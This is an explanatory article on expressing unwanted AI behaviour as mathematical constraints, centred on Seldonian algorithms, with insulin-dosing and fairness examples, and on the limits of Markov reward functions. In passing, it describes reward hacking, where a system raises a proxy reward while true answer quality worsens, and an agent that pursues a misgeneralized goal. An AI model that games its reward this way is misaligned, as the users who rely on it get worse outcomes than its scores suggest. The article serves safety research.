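# Turning a user's description of unwanted AI behaviour into a mathematical training objective

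## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Engineers who build AI systems by machine learning choose a quantity for the system to score well on, and an algorithm adjusts the system until the score is high. If someone wants the system to avoid a particular behaviour, that aim has to enter the calculation somehow. One proposal is to write the unwanted behaviour as a formula and give the formula to the learning algorithm. Stanford News (2019) stated the premise in a press release about work led by Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Emma Brunskill of Stanford. If people can define "unsafe" or "unfair" behaviour mathematically, it should be possible to create algorithms that learn from data how to avoid it "with high confidence". The question is which behaviours people can define this way, and whether having a definition makes it possible to create such algorithms.

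For example, a doctor might ask for an insulin pump that learns how a patient with type 1 diabetes responds, so that it could dose better. The patient's body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and the pump supplies what is missing. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which raises the risk of heart disease and other complications over the years. Too large a dose causes hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and even death. The doctor therefore sets one condition, which Thomas words as an instruction to the machine in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia".

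### Model, policy, objective, constraint

A model is a program with adjustable numbers inside it that turns an input into an output, and training is the process of setting those numbers from data. The pump's dose calculator is about as small as a model gets. Before each meal it recommends

dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

where CF is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), used this rule on simulated patients with a target of 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, a patient at 158 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate gets 4 + 6 = 10 units. Lower CR to 8.5 and the same meal calls for about 11. The language model behind a chatbot has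 billions of adjustable numbers where this one has two, and nobody could say by looking at them which ones would make it misbehave.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions or outputs. Here, each pair of values for CF and CR is a different policy. The training data are the records the algorithm learns from. For the pump, these are daily records of the settings in use and a glucose reading for every minute.

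Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from the outcomes of actions, without being given the right answers. It needs a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step or output. Thomas and colleagues took theirs from earlier diabetes research. Each minute gets a penalty, counted as a negative reward, that grows with the square of the distance between blood glucose and 108 mg/dL. The penalty for a low reading is twice that for a high one equally far off, so a reading 40 below loses 0.99 points and one 40 above loses 0.49. The objective, the quantity that training tries to maximize, is the expected daily average of these rewards.

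An objective like this one lets fewer hours of high glucose make up for a few more minutes of low glucose. If the engineer penalises low readings ten times as heavily instead of twice, the objective still allows that trade-off, only at a different ratio. A constraint comes closer to the doctor's request, because the trained system must meet it whatever its score on the objective. In the 2019 framework it takes the form g(θ) ≤ 0. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the trained system, here a dosing policy, and g is a function, chosen by the user, that measures unwanted behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The algorithm has only a sample of days to work from, and the sample may be unrepresentative, so the framework requires the constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, if the engineer repeated the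 whole procedure many times on fresh data, at most one run in twenty would return a policy that breaks the constraint.

Here, the user is the person who knows which behaviour is unwanted and says so, and the engineer is the person who designs the learning algorithm or trains the model. For Thomas and colleagues, users range from a child with a LEGO robotics kit to a scientist analysing research data. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about the same work, says that users are often experts in their own field but seldom in statistics. A specification is any statement of wanted or unwanted behaviour that training is supposed to follow. It may be a formula, a set of labelled examples or a written rule.

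Chatbots usually get their specification less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give preferred answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is still a mathematical formula, though nobody writes it by hand. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains, a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, whereas human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated.

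The reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that engineers train on in place of what the user cares about. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the proxy's imperfection by writing the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that the raters' choices happened to reward, such as length, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. A system can raise its score by increasing s while q gets worse, which is one form of reward hacking.

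### From a concern to behaviour in use

The doctor's request goes through several stages before it affects a patient. It begins as a concern that the patient might pass out at the wheel or not wake up. The next stage is a description. *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents with hypoglycemia* quotes one from the American Diabetes Association that uses no numbers: episodes of abnormally low glucose that expose a person to potential harm. That is probably close to what the doctor has in mind, but a pump can't compute "potential harm".

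The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) defines hypoglycemia more exactly, in three levels. Level 1 is a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL but no lower than 54. Level 2 is a reading below 54, where symptoms from the brain's lack of sugar begin. Level 3 is a severe event that alters the person's mental or physical state so much that they need someone else's help, whatever the glucose reading.

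The formula that Thomas and colleagues used for their main illustration keeps only the part of the reward function that penalises low readings. Each reading below 108 mg/dL gets a penalty of (reading − 108)² / 1623, every other reading gets zero, and the day's penalty is the average. The measure g(θ) is the expected daily penalty under the new policy minus that under the old one, so g(θ) ≤ 0 means the new policy's expected penalty is no higher than the old one's.

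But 108 is well above 70. A reading of 90 is healthy by the association's standards, and this formula still counts it as somewhat low. Suppose that under the old settings a typical day has 200 minutes at 90 mg/dL and nothing lower, and that the new settings replace those minutes with 15 minutes at 50 mg/dL. The squared distances add up to 64,800 for the old day and 50,460 for the new one, so by the formula, low blood glucose has fallen by more than a fifth. By the doctor's standards, the patient has gone from no hypoglycemia to 15 minutes of level 2 hypoglycemia every day, which is over the association's recommended limit of 1% of the time. This pair of days is hypothetical, and real settings might not produce it. Thomas and colleagues also say they aren't promoting this formula, and they tried others, including one based on time spent hypoglycemic. The example shows only that a formula described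 as measuring low blood glucose can score the worse of two days as better.

The user can also skip the algebra. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint of the framework, the user only needs to recognise bad behaviour, not know which policies cause it. The doctor goes through old glucose traces and marks the days that contain hypoglycemia. A marked day scores −1 and any other day 0, and g(θ) becomes the probability of a bad day under the new policy minus the probability under the old. This version handles the two days above correctly, but it treats one minute at 53 mg/dL and a whole afternoon at 35 as equally bad.

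The algorithm must then estimate g, because the true value is an average over all the days that could happen, and the records cover only the days that did happen, under the old settings. To judge a new policy, the algorithm gives extra weight to the days on which the pump used settings that the new policy favours. This works only if the settings varied. If the pump had always used one pair of values, the records would hold no direct evidence about any other pair. Training then searches for the policy with the best estimated objective among those that appear to meet the constraint. Finally, the pump goes back to the patient, who may catch flu or change jobs, and its behaviour may then differ from anything in the records. A difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use is called a distribution shift.

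Social scientists have long dealt with the first half of this path. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a four-level scheme from measurement theory to AI systems: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Somebody has to choose the groups, define demeaning text, and identify observable signs of it, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease, before annotators can count them. Keeping the levels apart lets people discuss whether the definition captures what they care about separately from whether the instrument measures what the definition describes. The people affected can join the discussion of the definition without training in machine learning, provided that someone has written the definition down. The scheme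 stops at the measurements because its subject is evaluation, whereas in training the system also changes in response to the measurement.

### Four premises

For the doctor's concern to end up as fewer unconscious patients, four things have to be true.

1. Some function of things the system can record expresses the behaviour.
2. That function is faithful: it classes as unwanted what the user would class as unwanted.
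3. The available data are enough to estimate the function's value.
4. Training against the function reduces the real behaviour, and the reduction lasts in use.

Whether a behaviour can be written as a function depends partly on what the system records. Level 2 hypoglycemia is easy to write this way because it is a threshold on a number the pump already stores. Level 3 depends on whether another person had to help, which someone would have to log because a glucose trace doesn't include it.

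Faithfulness depends on the user and the purpose. The American Diabetes Association recommends that most adults spend less than 4% of their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL and that older adults spend less than 1%, so a limit that matches the doctor's judgment for a 40-year-old patient may be too lax for an 80-year-old. There may also be no settled judgment to match. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that even a single person rarely has a coherent set of preferences for a function to copy.

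Even when a function is faithful, there may be too little data to estimate it. If a patient has a severe episode about once a year, two months of records will contain none roughly 85% of the time, and without any episodes in the data, an algorithm has little basis for comparing how often they occur under different policies.

Even a good estimate describes only the function, whereas Premise 4 is about the patient, both on the recorded days and next year.

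All four assume that somebody already had the concern. Thomas and colleagues state from the start that their framework does not address unwanted behaviour the user never considered and does not try to give machines morality or human-like values.

### A wrong specification or a failure to learn it

A trained system can misbehave because its specification was wrong (a specification failure) or because training failed to instil a correct specification (a generalization failure). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two because their remedies look very different, but acknowledges that in practice they often interact and make each other worse.

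The standard example of a correct specification that training did not instil comes from a video game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent whose task is to collect a coin and which receives a reward if and only if it does so. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives this kind of failure its name. The system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended, one that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. Training can also fail because an algorithm with little data may return a poor policy. For that reason, Thomas and colleagues argue, a penalty for harm in the objective does not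 by itself rule out a harmful result.

An imperfect formula is not necessarily to blame for unwanted behaviour, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares a policy's score on the human objective with its score on the specified one. It argues that a gap between the two doesn't establish a significant defect, because what matters is whether people would accept the resulting policy. For example, a low-glucose formula that starts counting at 108 may well lead to a dosing policy that any doctor would approve. The paper also asks investigators to determine whether an observed failure came from specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before they blame the objective.

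A bad night on the pump therefore has several possible explanations. The formula may have scored replacing 200 harmless minutes with 15 dangerous ones as an improvement, in which case more data would only have led the algorithm more reliably to the wrong policy. Or the formula may have measured time below 54 mg/dL, exactly as the doctor wished, but a lucky month of records made a bad policy look safe; more data would probably have exposed it. The patient may have taken up running since the records ended. Or the sensor may have read 40 mg/dL too high that evening, which, with CF at 12.5, adds 3.2 units of insulin to the dose even under a sound policy.

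## Algorithms that take the user's constraint as input

When a limit on hypoglycemia is only a penalty inside the objective, training can exceed the limit to improve another part of the objective, and a harmful policy can look safe if a month of records happens to show little harm. Thomas and colleagues designed their framework to address both problems. They call the algorithms built with it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots must never harm a person, but they can't be certain that any action is harmless, so they end up unable to act. Thomas explains in the UMass Amherst press release that Seldon's solution is to reason about safety in probabilities.

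### A requirement on the algorithm

In ordinary machine learning, the engineer chooses a set of possible solutions and an objective, and the algorithm searches the set for the solution that scores highest on the objective. A solution is whatever training produces, such as a dosing policy or a formula that predicts grades. A user who wants to prevent a behaviour can either remove the solutions that produce it from the set (a hard constraint) or subtract a penalty for it from the objective (a soft constraint).

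Hard constraints work well when someone can recognise a bad solution by looking at it. A physician can rule out every carbohydrate ratio below 8.5, for example. But nobody can remove all the settings that would give a particular patient more hypoglycemia, because nobody knows in advance which ones those are. The algorithm has to work that out from data, and data can mislead. The framework therefore sets this requirement:

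Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it returns when trained on D. As before, g measures the unwanted behaviour and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Only D is random. Whether a particular dosing policy raises the patient's average level of hypoglycemia is not a matter of chance, but a different month of records might have led the algorithm to return a different policy. The inequality is a condition on the algorithm, and the engineer has to make sure it holds before anyone has collected the data or chosen g.

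Thomas and colleagues reject the easier-sounding rule of picking the best-scoring solution among all those that the data show to be safe with 95% confidence. With many candidates, an unsafe one can too easily look safe by chance. Suppose there are 20 unsafe solutions and each has a 5% chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, at least one will look safe 64% of the time, and in the worst case this happens every time. An algorithm that searches for the highest score may well choose that solution.

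Designing a Seldonian algorithm takes three steps. First, the engineer states the goal mathematically, which is to find the algorithm with the greatest expected usefulness among all those that satisfy the requirement for every constraint. Each constraint has its own g and δ. Next, the engineer designs an interface that lets users choose g from a broad class of functions without having to know its value for any solution. Finally, the engineer builds the algorithm. The engineer must ensure that it satisfies the constraints but only has to try to make it as useful as possible, because finding the best algorithm is generally intractable. Thomas and colleagues deliberately give the engineer more work than usual, because a user who knows a great deal about diabetes may not know any statistics.

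### Candidate selection and the safety test

Their algorithm for linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, randomly sets aside 20% of the data to choose one candidate solution and keeps the other 80% for a safety test. It looks for the candidate with the best objective among those likely to pass the test. To be cautious, the more practical version doubles the test's margin of error when predicting whether a candidate will pass. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by the same group, calls this doubling a hack and invites readers to replace it with something more principled.

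The safety test then calculates an upper bound on g for the candidate, one that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs its own data because the algorithm picked the candidate partly for looking safe on the first 20%, so reusing that data would make the candidate look safer than it is.

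Hoeffding's inequality is one way to get the bound. It adds a margin of b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the average over m records, where b is the range of values a record can take. Suppose a user wants the behaviour to occur in at most 5% of cases, with δ = 0.05, and the candidate shows it in 30 of 1,000 test records. Each record counts as 0 or 1, so b is 1 and the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The upper bound is then 6.9%, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found even though the observed rate is 3%. At the same rate, the candidate would need about 3,750 records to pass.

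Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide margin because it holds for any distribution of values within the range. Student's t-test, a standard statistical method, bases the margin on how much the records vary. It gives an upper bound of 3.9% for the same 1,000 records, so the candidate passes. The candidate would pass even with 6 bad records out of 200. But the t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only six bad records. A candidate with a true rate just above 5% would produce six or fewer bad records out of 200 about 12% of the time, so the test would pass it more than twice as often as δ allows.

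Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. They defend such algorithms because scientists use the same approximations throughout high-risk medical research, and they want engineers to state the assumptions. Their main results on grades and all their results on insulin come from quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so the 95% in those experiments is approximate.

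When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the user cannot tell from this answer whether there are too few data or whether no solution could satisfy the constraints. For the insulin pump, the answer does no harm because the patient keeps the old settings. It is less useful when someone has to make a decision and has no existing method to fall back on. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would meet every constraint, so the engineer's goal has to give that answer a low value.

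The tutorial warns that a user who gets No Solution Found must use entirely new data in the next safety test, because repeated tests on the same records make it more likely that a policy that breaks the constraint will pass by chance. Even with new data, the risk adds up across runs, so twelve monthly runs with δ = 0.05 could have up to a 60% chance of returning at least one such policy.

### How an accurate predictor can be unfair

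The supplement to the 2019 paper has an example in which the user needs a constraint even when fitting a straight line. A company wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a number x that rates their résumés. Half the applicants belong to group A, whose aptitude averages 1, and half to group B, whose aptitude averages −1. Within each group, aptitude follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rating equals aptitude plus random noise, which has the same distribution for both groups and a standard deviation of 1. The company doesn't know which group a new applicant belongs to.

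The unwanted behaviour is predicting too low for one group and too high for the other. Thomas and colleagues measure it with d, the average error for group A minus the average error for group B, where an error is the prediction minus the true aptitude. Higher average predictions for group A do not count as unfair by this measure, because that group's average aptitude is higher.

Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest mean squared error. Over all applicants, aptitude has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 1 from the difference between them. Noise adds another 1, so the rating has a variance of 3. The best slope is the covariance of rating and aptitude, which is 2, divided by the variance of the rating, so the line predicts 2x/3. It shrinks every rating by a third because part of an extreme rating is probably luck. Group A's average rating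 is 1, so its average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. Group B's average prediction is −2/3, which is 1/3 too high, so the gap d is −0.67.

Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and found the same average gap, −0.67. More data would not help, because 2x/3 is the line that unlimited data would give. The example has no biased records or underrepresented group, so these can't be the cause either. In the supplement, they also rule out the straight line as the cause, arguing that no curve could predict better. That isn't quite right, because with two overlapping bell curves the best predictor bends slightly, but it still leaves a gap of about 0.65. The gap comes from the objective, because the line that minimises squared error does not make the average errors equal.

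### A penalty weight or a tolerance

With a Seldonian algorithm, the company sets g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where the tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest gap in average error that it will accept, and chooses ε = 0.1. For a line through zero with slope b, the gap has size 2(1 − b). Raising the slope from 0.67 to 0.95 cuts the gap to 0.1 but raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. The company may or may not think this worthwhile, but it can understand what it is asking for, because ε is in the same units as aptitude.

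With a soft constraint, the company would instead have to choose λ (lambda), the weight of the penalty in the objective −(mean squared error) − λ|d|. This weight is the extra squared error the company would accept for each unit of gap removed, and few people have a view on how large it should be. To find the right value, Thomas and colleagues trained the model 1,000 times on fresh samples at each of various weights and graphed the results. Keeping the average gap under 0.1 required a λ of about 4.9. A real company couldn't make such a graph because it has only one set of records.

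The λ that a user needs also depends on how the penalty is scaled, while an ε of 0.1 means the same thing at any scale. With unlimited data, the formula printed in the supplement needs a λ of only 0.85, so the experiment's code may have scaled the penalty differently.

Even with a well-chosen λ, penalised regression can return a line with a large true gap, because it always returns a line and the gap in a small sample may happen to be near zero. In 200 trials per sample size, the Seldonian algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line with a gap above 0.1. But it needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a line more often than not, and few companies have measured the performance of that many past applicants. The quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000 and kept its failure rate below 5%.

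Penalties are still useful for preferences the user is willing to trade. A doctor might mildly prefer policies that use less insulin, because high insulin levels have some long-term ill effects, but would accept more insulin for better glucose control. Thomas and colleagues put preferences of this kind in the objective and keep constraints for what the user refuses to trade. They also built a version of the regression algorithm with both a penalty and a safety test. A badly chosen λ can make this version less accurate or cause it to return No Solution Found, but the limit on the gap still applies.

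### Typing an equation or labelling records

The framework leaves the interface open, and Thomas and colleagues built two. In the first, the user types an equation. Someone who wants a classifier to miss qualified men and qualified women about equally often can enter

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

where FN is the false negative rate, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks as negative. The engineer supplies building blocks such as FN[male] in advance, each with a method for estimating it, and the user combines them with ordinary arithmetic.

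The UMass tutorial describes how the algorithm turns the equation a user types into a safety test, using a method proposed by team member Stephen Giguere. The algorithm breaks the equation into a tree of operations, calculates a range for each basic quantity, and combines the ranges up the tree. Suppose the user wants the mean squared errors for men and women to differ by at most 1, and the data place the error between 2.0 and 2.4 for men and between 1.7 and 2.1 for women. The difference then lies between −0.1 and 0.7, so its absolute value is at most 0.7. The constraint function g is this absolute value minus the tolerance of 1, so its upper bound is −0.3. The candidate passes because this bound is not above zero. This method lets users write equations that nobody planned for, including ratios that are hard to estimate directly.

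Later software made this interface easier to use. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) lets users drag the building blocks into place in a window or start from one of five ready-made fairness constraints. In a loan example from a tutorial on the toolkit's website, Seldonian ML, the approval rate for each sex must be at least 90% of the rate for the other, and this constraint must hold with 95% confidence. The user doesn't have to do any statistics but still has to know that they care about the ratio of approval rates.

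The second interface is the labelling of past records, as when the doctor marks the days that contain hypoglycemia. Thomas and colleagues built it for reinforcement learning, with

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

H is a history, which for the pump is one day of glucose readings. θ₀ is the current policy, and θ is the proposed one. The function r′ scores each day, with lower scores for worse days, and E is the average over all the days a policy could produce. If the proposed policy would lower the average score, g is positive and the policy breaks the constraint. If the scores are the doctor's marks, g is the increase in the probability of a marked day.

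The formula compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy had a high rate of bad days, the new policy can have a high one too. The UMass tutorial notes that the user can replace the old policy's rate with a fixed limit, such as one bad day in fifty.

Labels suit reinforcement learning because the records already contain outcomes. They are harder to use with a classifier, where the user might have to judge every possible answer for every record. A system that predicts a number has infinitely many possible answers, so the user has to supply a labelling function, which requires much of the work that labels were supposed to avoid.

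### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues ran a test on real data from 43,303 university students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. A university could use such predictions to filter applications. The constraint was the one from the résumé example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. For each student's prediction, they trained on all the other students. They then compared the average prediction errors for women and men.

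| Method | Women's average error minus men's, in grade points |
|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Regression with penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Regression with penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

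The three standard methods predicted too low for women and too high for men, with a gap of more than a quarter of a grade point between the two errors. All the quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap within 0.05 and never returned No Solution Found. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the smaller gap does not mean better predictions. A penalty of λ = 1 was nearly enough here, whereas the résumé problem needed about 4.9, so choosing λ from experience with one dataset would have worked poorly on the other.

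This experiment is weak evidence for the 95% guarantee, though, because any two of its 43,303 training sets differ by only one student, so they are almost the same experiment repeated. A second experiment on the same students tested the guarantee more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0. The researchers drew 250 fresh training samples at each of many sample sizes, then checked every classifier on a larger group of students that it had not trained on.

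The experiment used five definitions of fairness between women and men. Demographic parity looks at the difference between how often the classifier predicts success for each group, and disparate impact looks at the ratio. Equal opportunity compares false negatives, predictive equality compares false positives, and equalized odds compares both. Some of the tolerances were loose. For example, demographic parity allowed the rates to differ by 15 percentage points. Some definitions of fairness conflict, so the user has to choose among them, which the typed interface allows.

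The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers stayed below the 5% failure limit for all five definitions of fairness at every sample size. Standard classifiers were usually unfair. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, other teams' methods for making classifiers fairer, each exceeded the limit under at least one definition.

That comparison is partly lopsided. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact, one of the five definitions. The version of Fairlearn in the experiment had code for only two, so the researchers had it enforce equalized odds for the other three. Its failures on those three show the value of a flexible interface more than a fault in Fairlearn. But on small samples, both methods often returned unfair classifiers even under definitions they were designed for. They always return a classifier, whereas the Seldonian algorithms could return No Solution Found, and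 often did on small samples. With enough data, the Seldonian classifiers were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

A tutorial on Seldonian ML repeats this experiment with fewer trials, aiming for the same general trends rather than identical results. The tutorial comes from the group that develops the method, so it helps others check the work but is not an independent test.

### Dosing insulin in a simulator

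The insulin experiment used a computer model of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of diabetes treatments. The main simulated patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Thomas and colleagues assumed a physician had allowed carbohydrate ratios (CR) from 8.5 to 11 and correction factors (CF) from 10 to 15. These ranges included good settings near a CR of 10 and bad ones near 8.5 that caused frequent hypoglycemia. Each day the pump used a random CR and CF from these ranges.

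The algorithm chose among 27 smaller regions, each covering a quarter of the physician's range. Because there were so few, it tested them all on the same data instead of splitting the data and testing a single candidate. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, it allowed each bound a chance of error of 0.05/28, or about 0.2%. The evidence for each region came mainly from the days whose settings fell inside it, about 19 of the 75 days on record. A rough model of a similar patient helped reduce the noise in these small samples.

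For comparison, the researchers ran a similar algorithm without the constraint, which returned the region with the best predicted objective. Although the objective penalised low blood glucose, with little data the algorithm still often chose settings that made it worse, and it needed about 75 days of records to avoid this 95% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood glucose worse in any of the 200 trials. It began to propose new settings after about a month of data, did so frequently by about 75 days, and always did so with roughly half a year. Requiring confidence before changing the settings therefore caused little delay here. Without the rough patient model, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes made low blood glucose worse, but well under 5% of the time.

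The experiment's measure of low glucose starts counting at 108 mg/dL, so it could in principle reward a policy that causes a few minutes of dangerous lows. That didn't happen for this patient, who spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL under the initial settings. The algorithm reduced that figure in every trial. When the researchers constrained time below 70 directly, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes of the day then provide no information. A doctor who wants the more faithful measure may therefore have to wait longer for an improvement.

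The researchers repeated the experiment with all ten adults in the simulator and four different constraints, and the failure rate stayed well below 5% each time. This is good evidence that the method works when the days ahead resemble the recorded ones. But simulated patients don't change in the ways real ones do, such as by catching flu or taking up running, and this simulation left out physical activity. Thomas and colleagues call the work a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the resulting policies to treat patients.

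### Later uses

Researchers have since applied the approach to other kinds of learning. According to UMass Amherst, members of the group presented related algorithms within weeks of the *Science* paper to predict loan repayment and reoffending and to improve an online tutorial. Later algorithms handle several objectives or changing environments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the data split and safety test to language models.

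*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Its example is a warehouse robot working among robots from other manufacturers, some cautious and some reckless. The engineer supplies records of past interactions, a list of candidate policies and a list of policies the teammates might follow. The algorithm finds which teammate policies best fit the recorded behaviour and uses them to estimate how each candidate would perform. It then returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that pass the safety test.

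The Seldonian algorithm was tested on three games. In the simplest, three agents advance along a chain of ten states only when they all choose the same action, and the constraint required a minimum level of agreement. An algorithm that looked only at reward picked a policy below that minimum 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the amount of data, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, the Seldonian algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded games before it began to return policies regularly. The version based on the t-test occasionally chose a bad policy when it had very little data, which is expected because its guarantee is approximate. In the largest game, in which agents gather food together, the algorithm had about a 75% chance of returning a policy with 10,000 recorded games.

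So the method works beyond a single patient, but the test environments are still small. The largest has about 31,000 combinations of state and action. The engineer also has to list the candidates and the possible teammates in advance, and the teammates must not change their behaviour after the recording. Larger problems would probably require neural networks in place of the exact calculations, but Zorzi and colleagues tried this without success.

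*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing model that somebody else trained. This is an obstacle for someone who buys a finished system. The paper's method is meant to regulate such models, but it limits the average loss and gives no high-probability bound.

### Behaviour that nobody thought of

All these uses require somebody to supply g. In the insulin experiment, the settings that reduced low blood glucose often increased the time the patient spent above 180 mg/dL. The objective penalised high readings only half as heavily as low ones, and no constraint covered them. When Thomas and colleagues reran the experiment with a constraint on time above 180 mg/dL, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. Each of the 27 regions either increased that time or made the objective worse.

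The researchers could add this constraint because they already knew about high blood sugar and had plotted it. If the new settings had also disturbed the patient's sleep, the experiment would not have detected it. The guarantee limits only g, so training can worsen an unmeasured side effect by any amount if doing so raises the objective. More data would not help, because the algorithm does not estimate the side effect. The framework therefore cannot replace moral judgment, because it enforces the user's list of unwanted behaviours but cannot add to it.

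A broader constraint can narrow the gap. One constraint in the insulin experiment applied to the objective itself, so the algorithm could change the settings only if there was high confidence that the overall score would not fall. This covers every side effect that the objective measures, but no others. Labels may cover more, because a doctor can mark every day on which anything went wrong without having predicted the kinds of harm, as long as the doctor notices them afterwards.

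However, users can only label behaviour that has been recorded. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger during a match. Hoag and colleagues use the case to show that some unwanted behaviour is hard for a non-expert to write as mathematics, and they say that users should be able to forbid it anyway. Anyone watching could have labelled that match as unacceptable. To label such an event before it happened to a real child, the robot's makers would have needed a simulation with a child's hand on the board, and someone would have had to think of including the hand.

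## Which behaviours a reward function or a logical formula can express

If somebody has thought of the unwanted behaviour and the system records everything relevant to it, whether a formula can express the behaviour depends on the kind of formula. Most reinforcement learning uses a reward function, and the field has long worked from the reward hypothesis, the claim that whatever people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested how far the hypothesis holds.

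They studied the standard type, a Markov reward function, in which the reward for a step depends only on the current situation (the state), the action, and possibly the next state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward from the starting state, usually with discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, for every step of delay.

### Alice's three kinds of task

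Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, by choosing his rewards. Alice can define the task in three ways. She can list the acceptable policies and reject all others. She can rank policies, for example as great, good and terrible, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions, to convey details such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reaching an intermediate point in under twenty.

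For each kind, Abel and colleagues proved that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward function. An example with two states and two actions shows why. A simplified pump gives a normal or a high dose at breakfast and again at dinner, and the state is the meal. The doctor finds three of the four policies equally acceptable but forbids a high dose at both meals. The engineer chooses four rewards: b₁ and b₂ for a normal and a high dose at breakfast, and d₁ and d₂ for the same doses at dinner. The table leaves out discounting because it doesn't change the argument.

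| Breakfast | Dinner | Reward for the day | Doctor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | b₁ + d₁ | Acceptable |
| Normal | High | b₁ + d₂ | Acceptable |
| High | Normal | b₂ + d₁ | Acceptable |
| High | High | b₂ + d₂ | Forbidden |

If the first two policies have equal totals, then d₁ = d₂. If the first and third have equal totals, then b₁ = b₂. These two equalities make the fourth policy's total equal to the others, so any reward function that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal.

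A reward function can handle this case if Alice lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each is near-optimal and beats every unacceptable one. A reward of 0 for a normal dose and −1 for a high dose gives totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2, which puts the forbidden policy last. These rewards favour normal doses, though the doctor had no such preference. That does no harm by itself, but if the engineer adds a reward for glucose control that gives a high dose more than 1 extra point at each meal, the forbidden policy gets the highest total.

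The same relaxation doesn't make "always go in the same direction" expressible. In this task, the learner moves around a grid, the state is its position, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. The pump's equivalent is "give the same dose at both meals". The totals of the two acceptable policies, normal–normal and high–high, add up to b₁ + b₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do the totals of the two mixed policies. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both mixed ones. The reward could express this task only if its value at dinner depended on the dose at breakfast.

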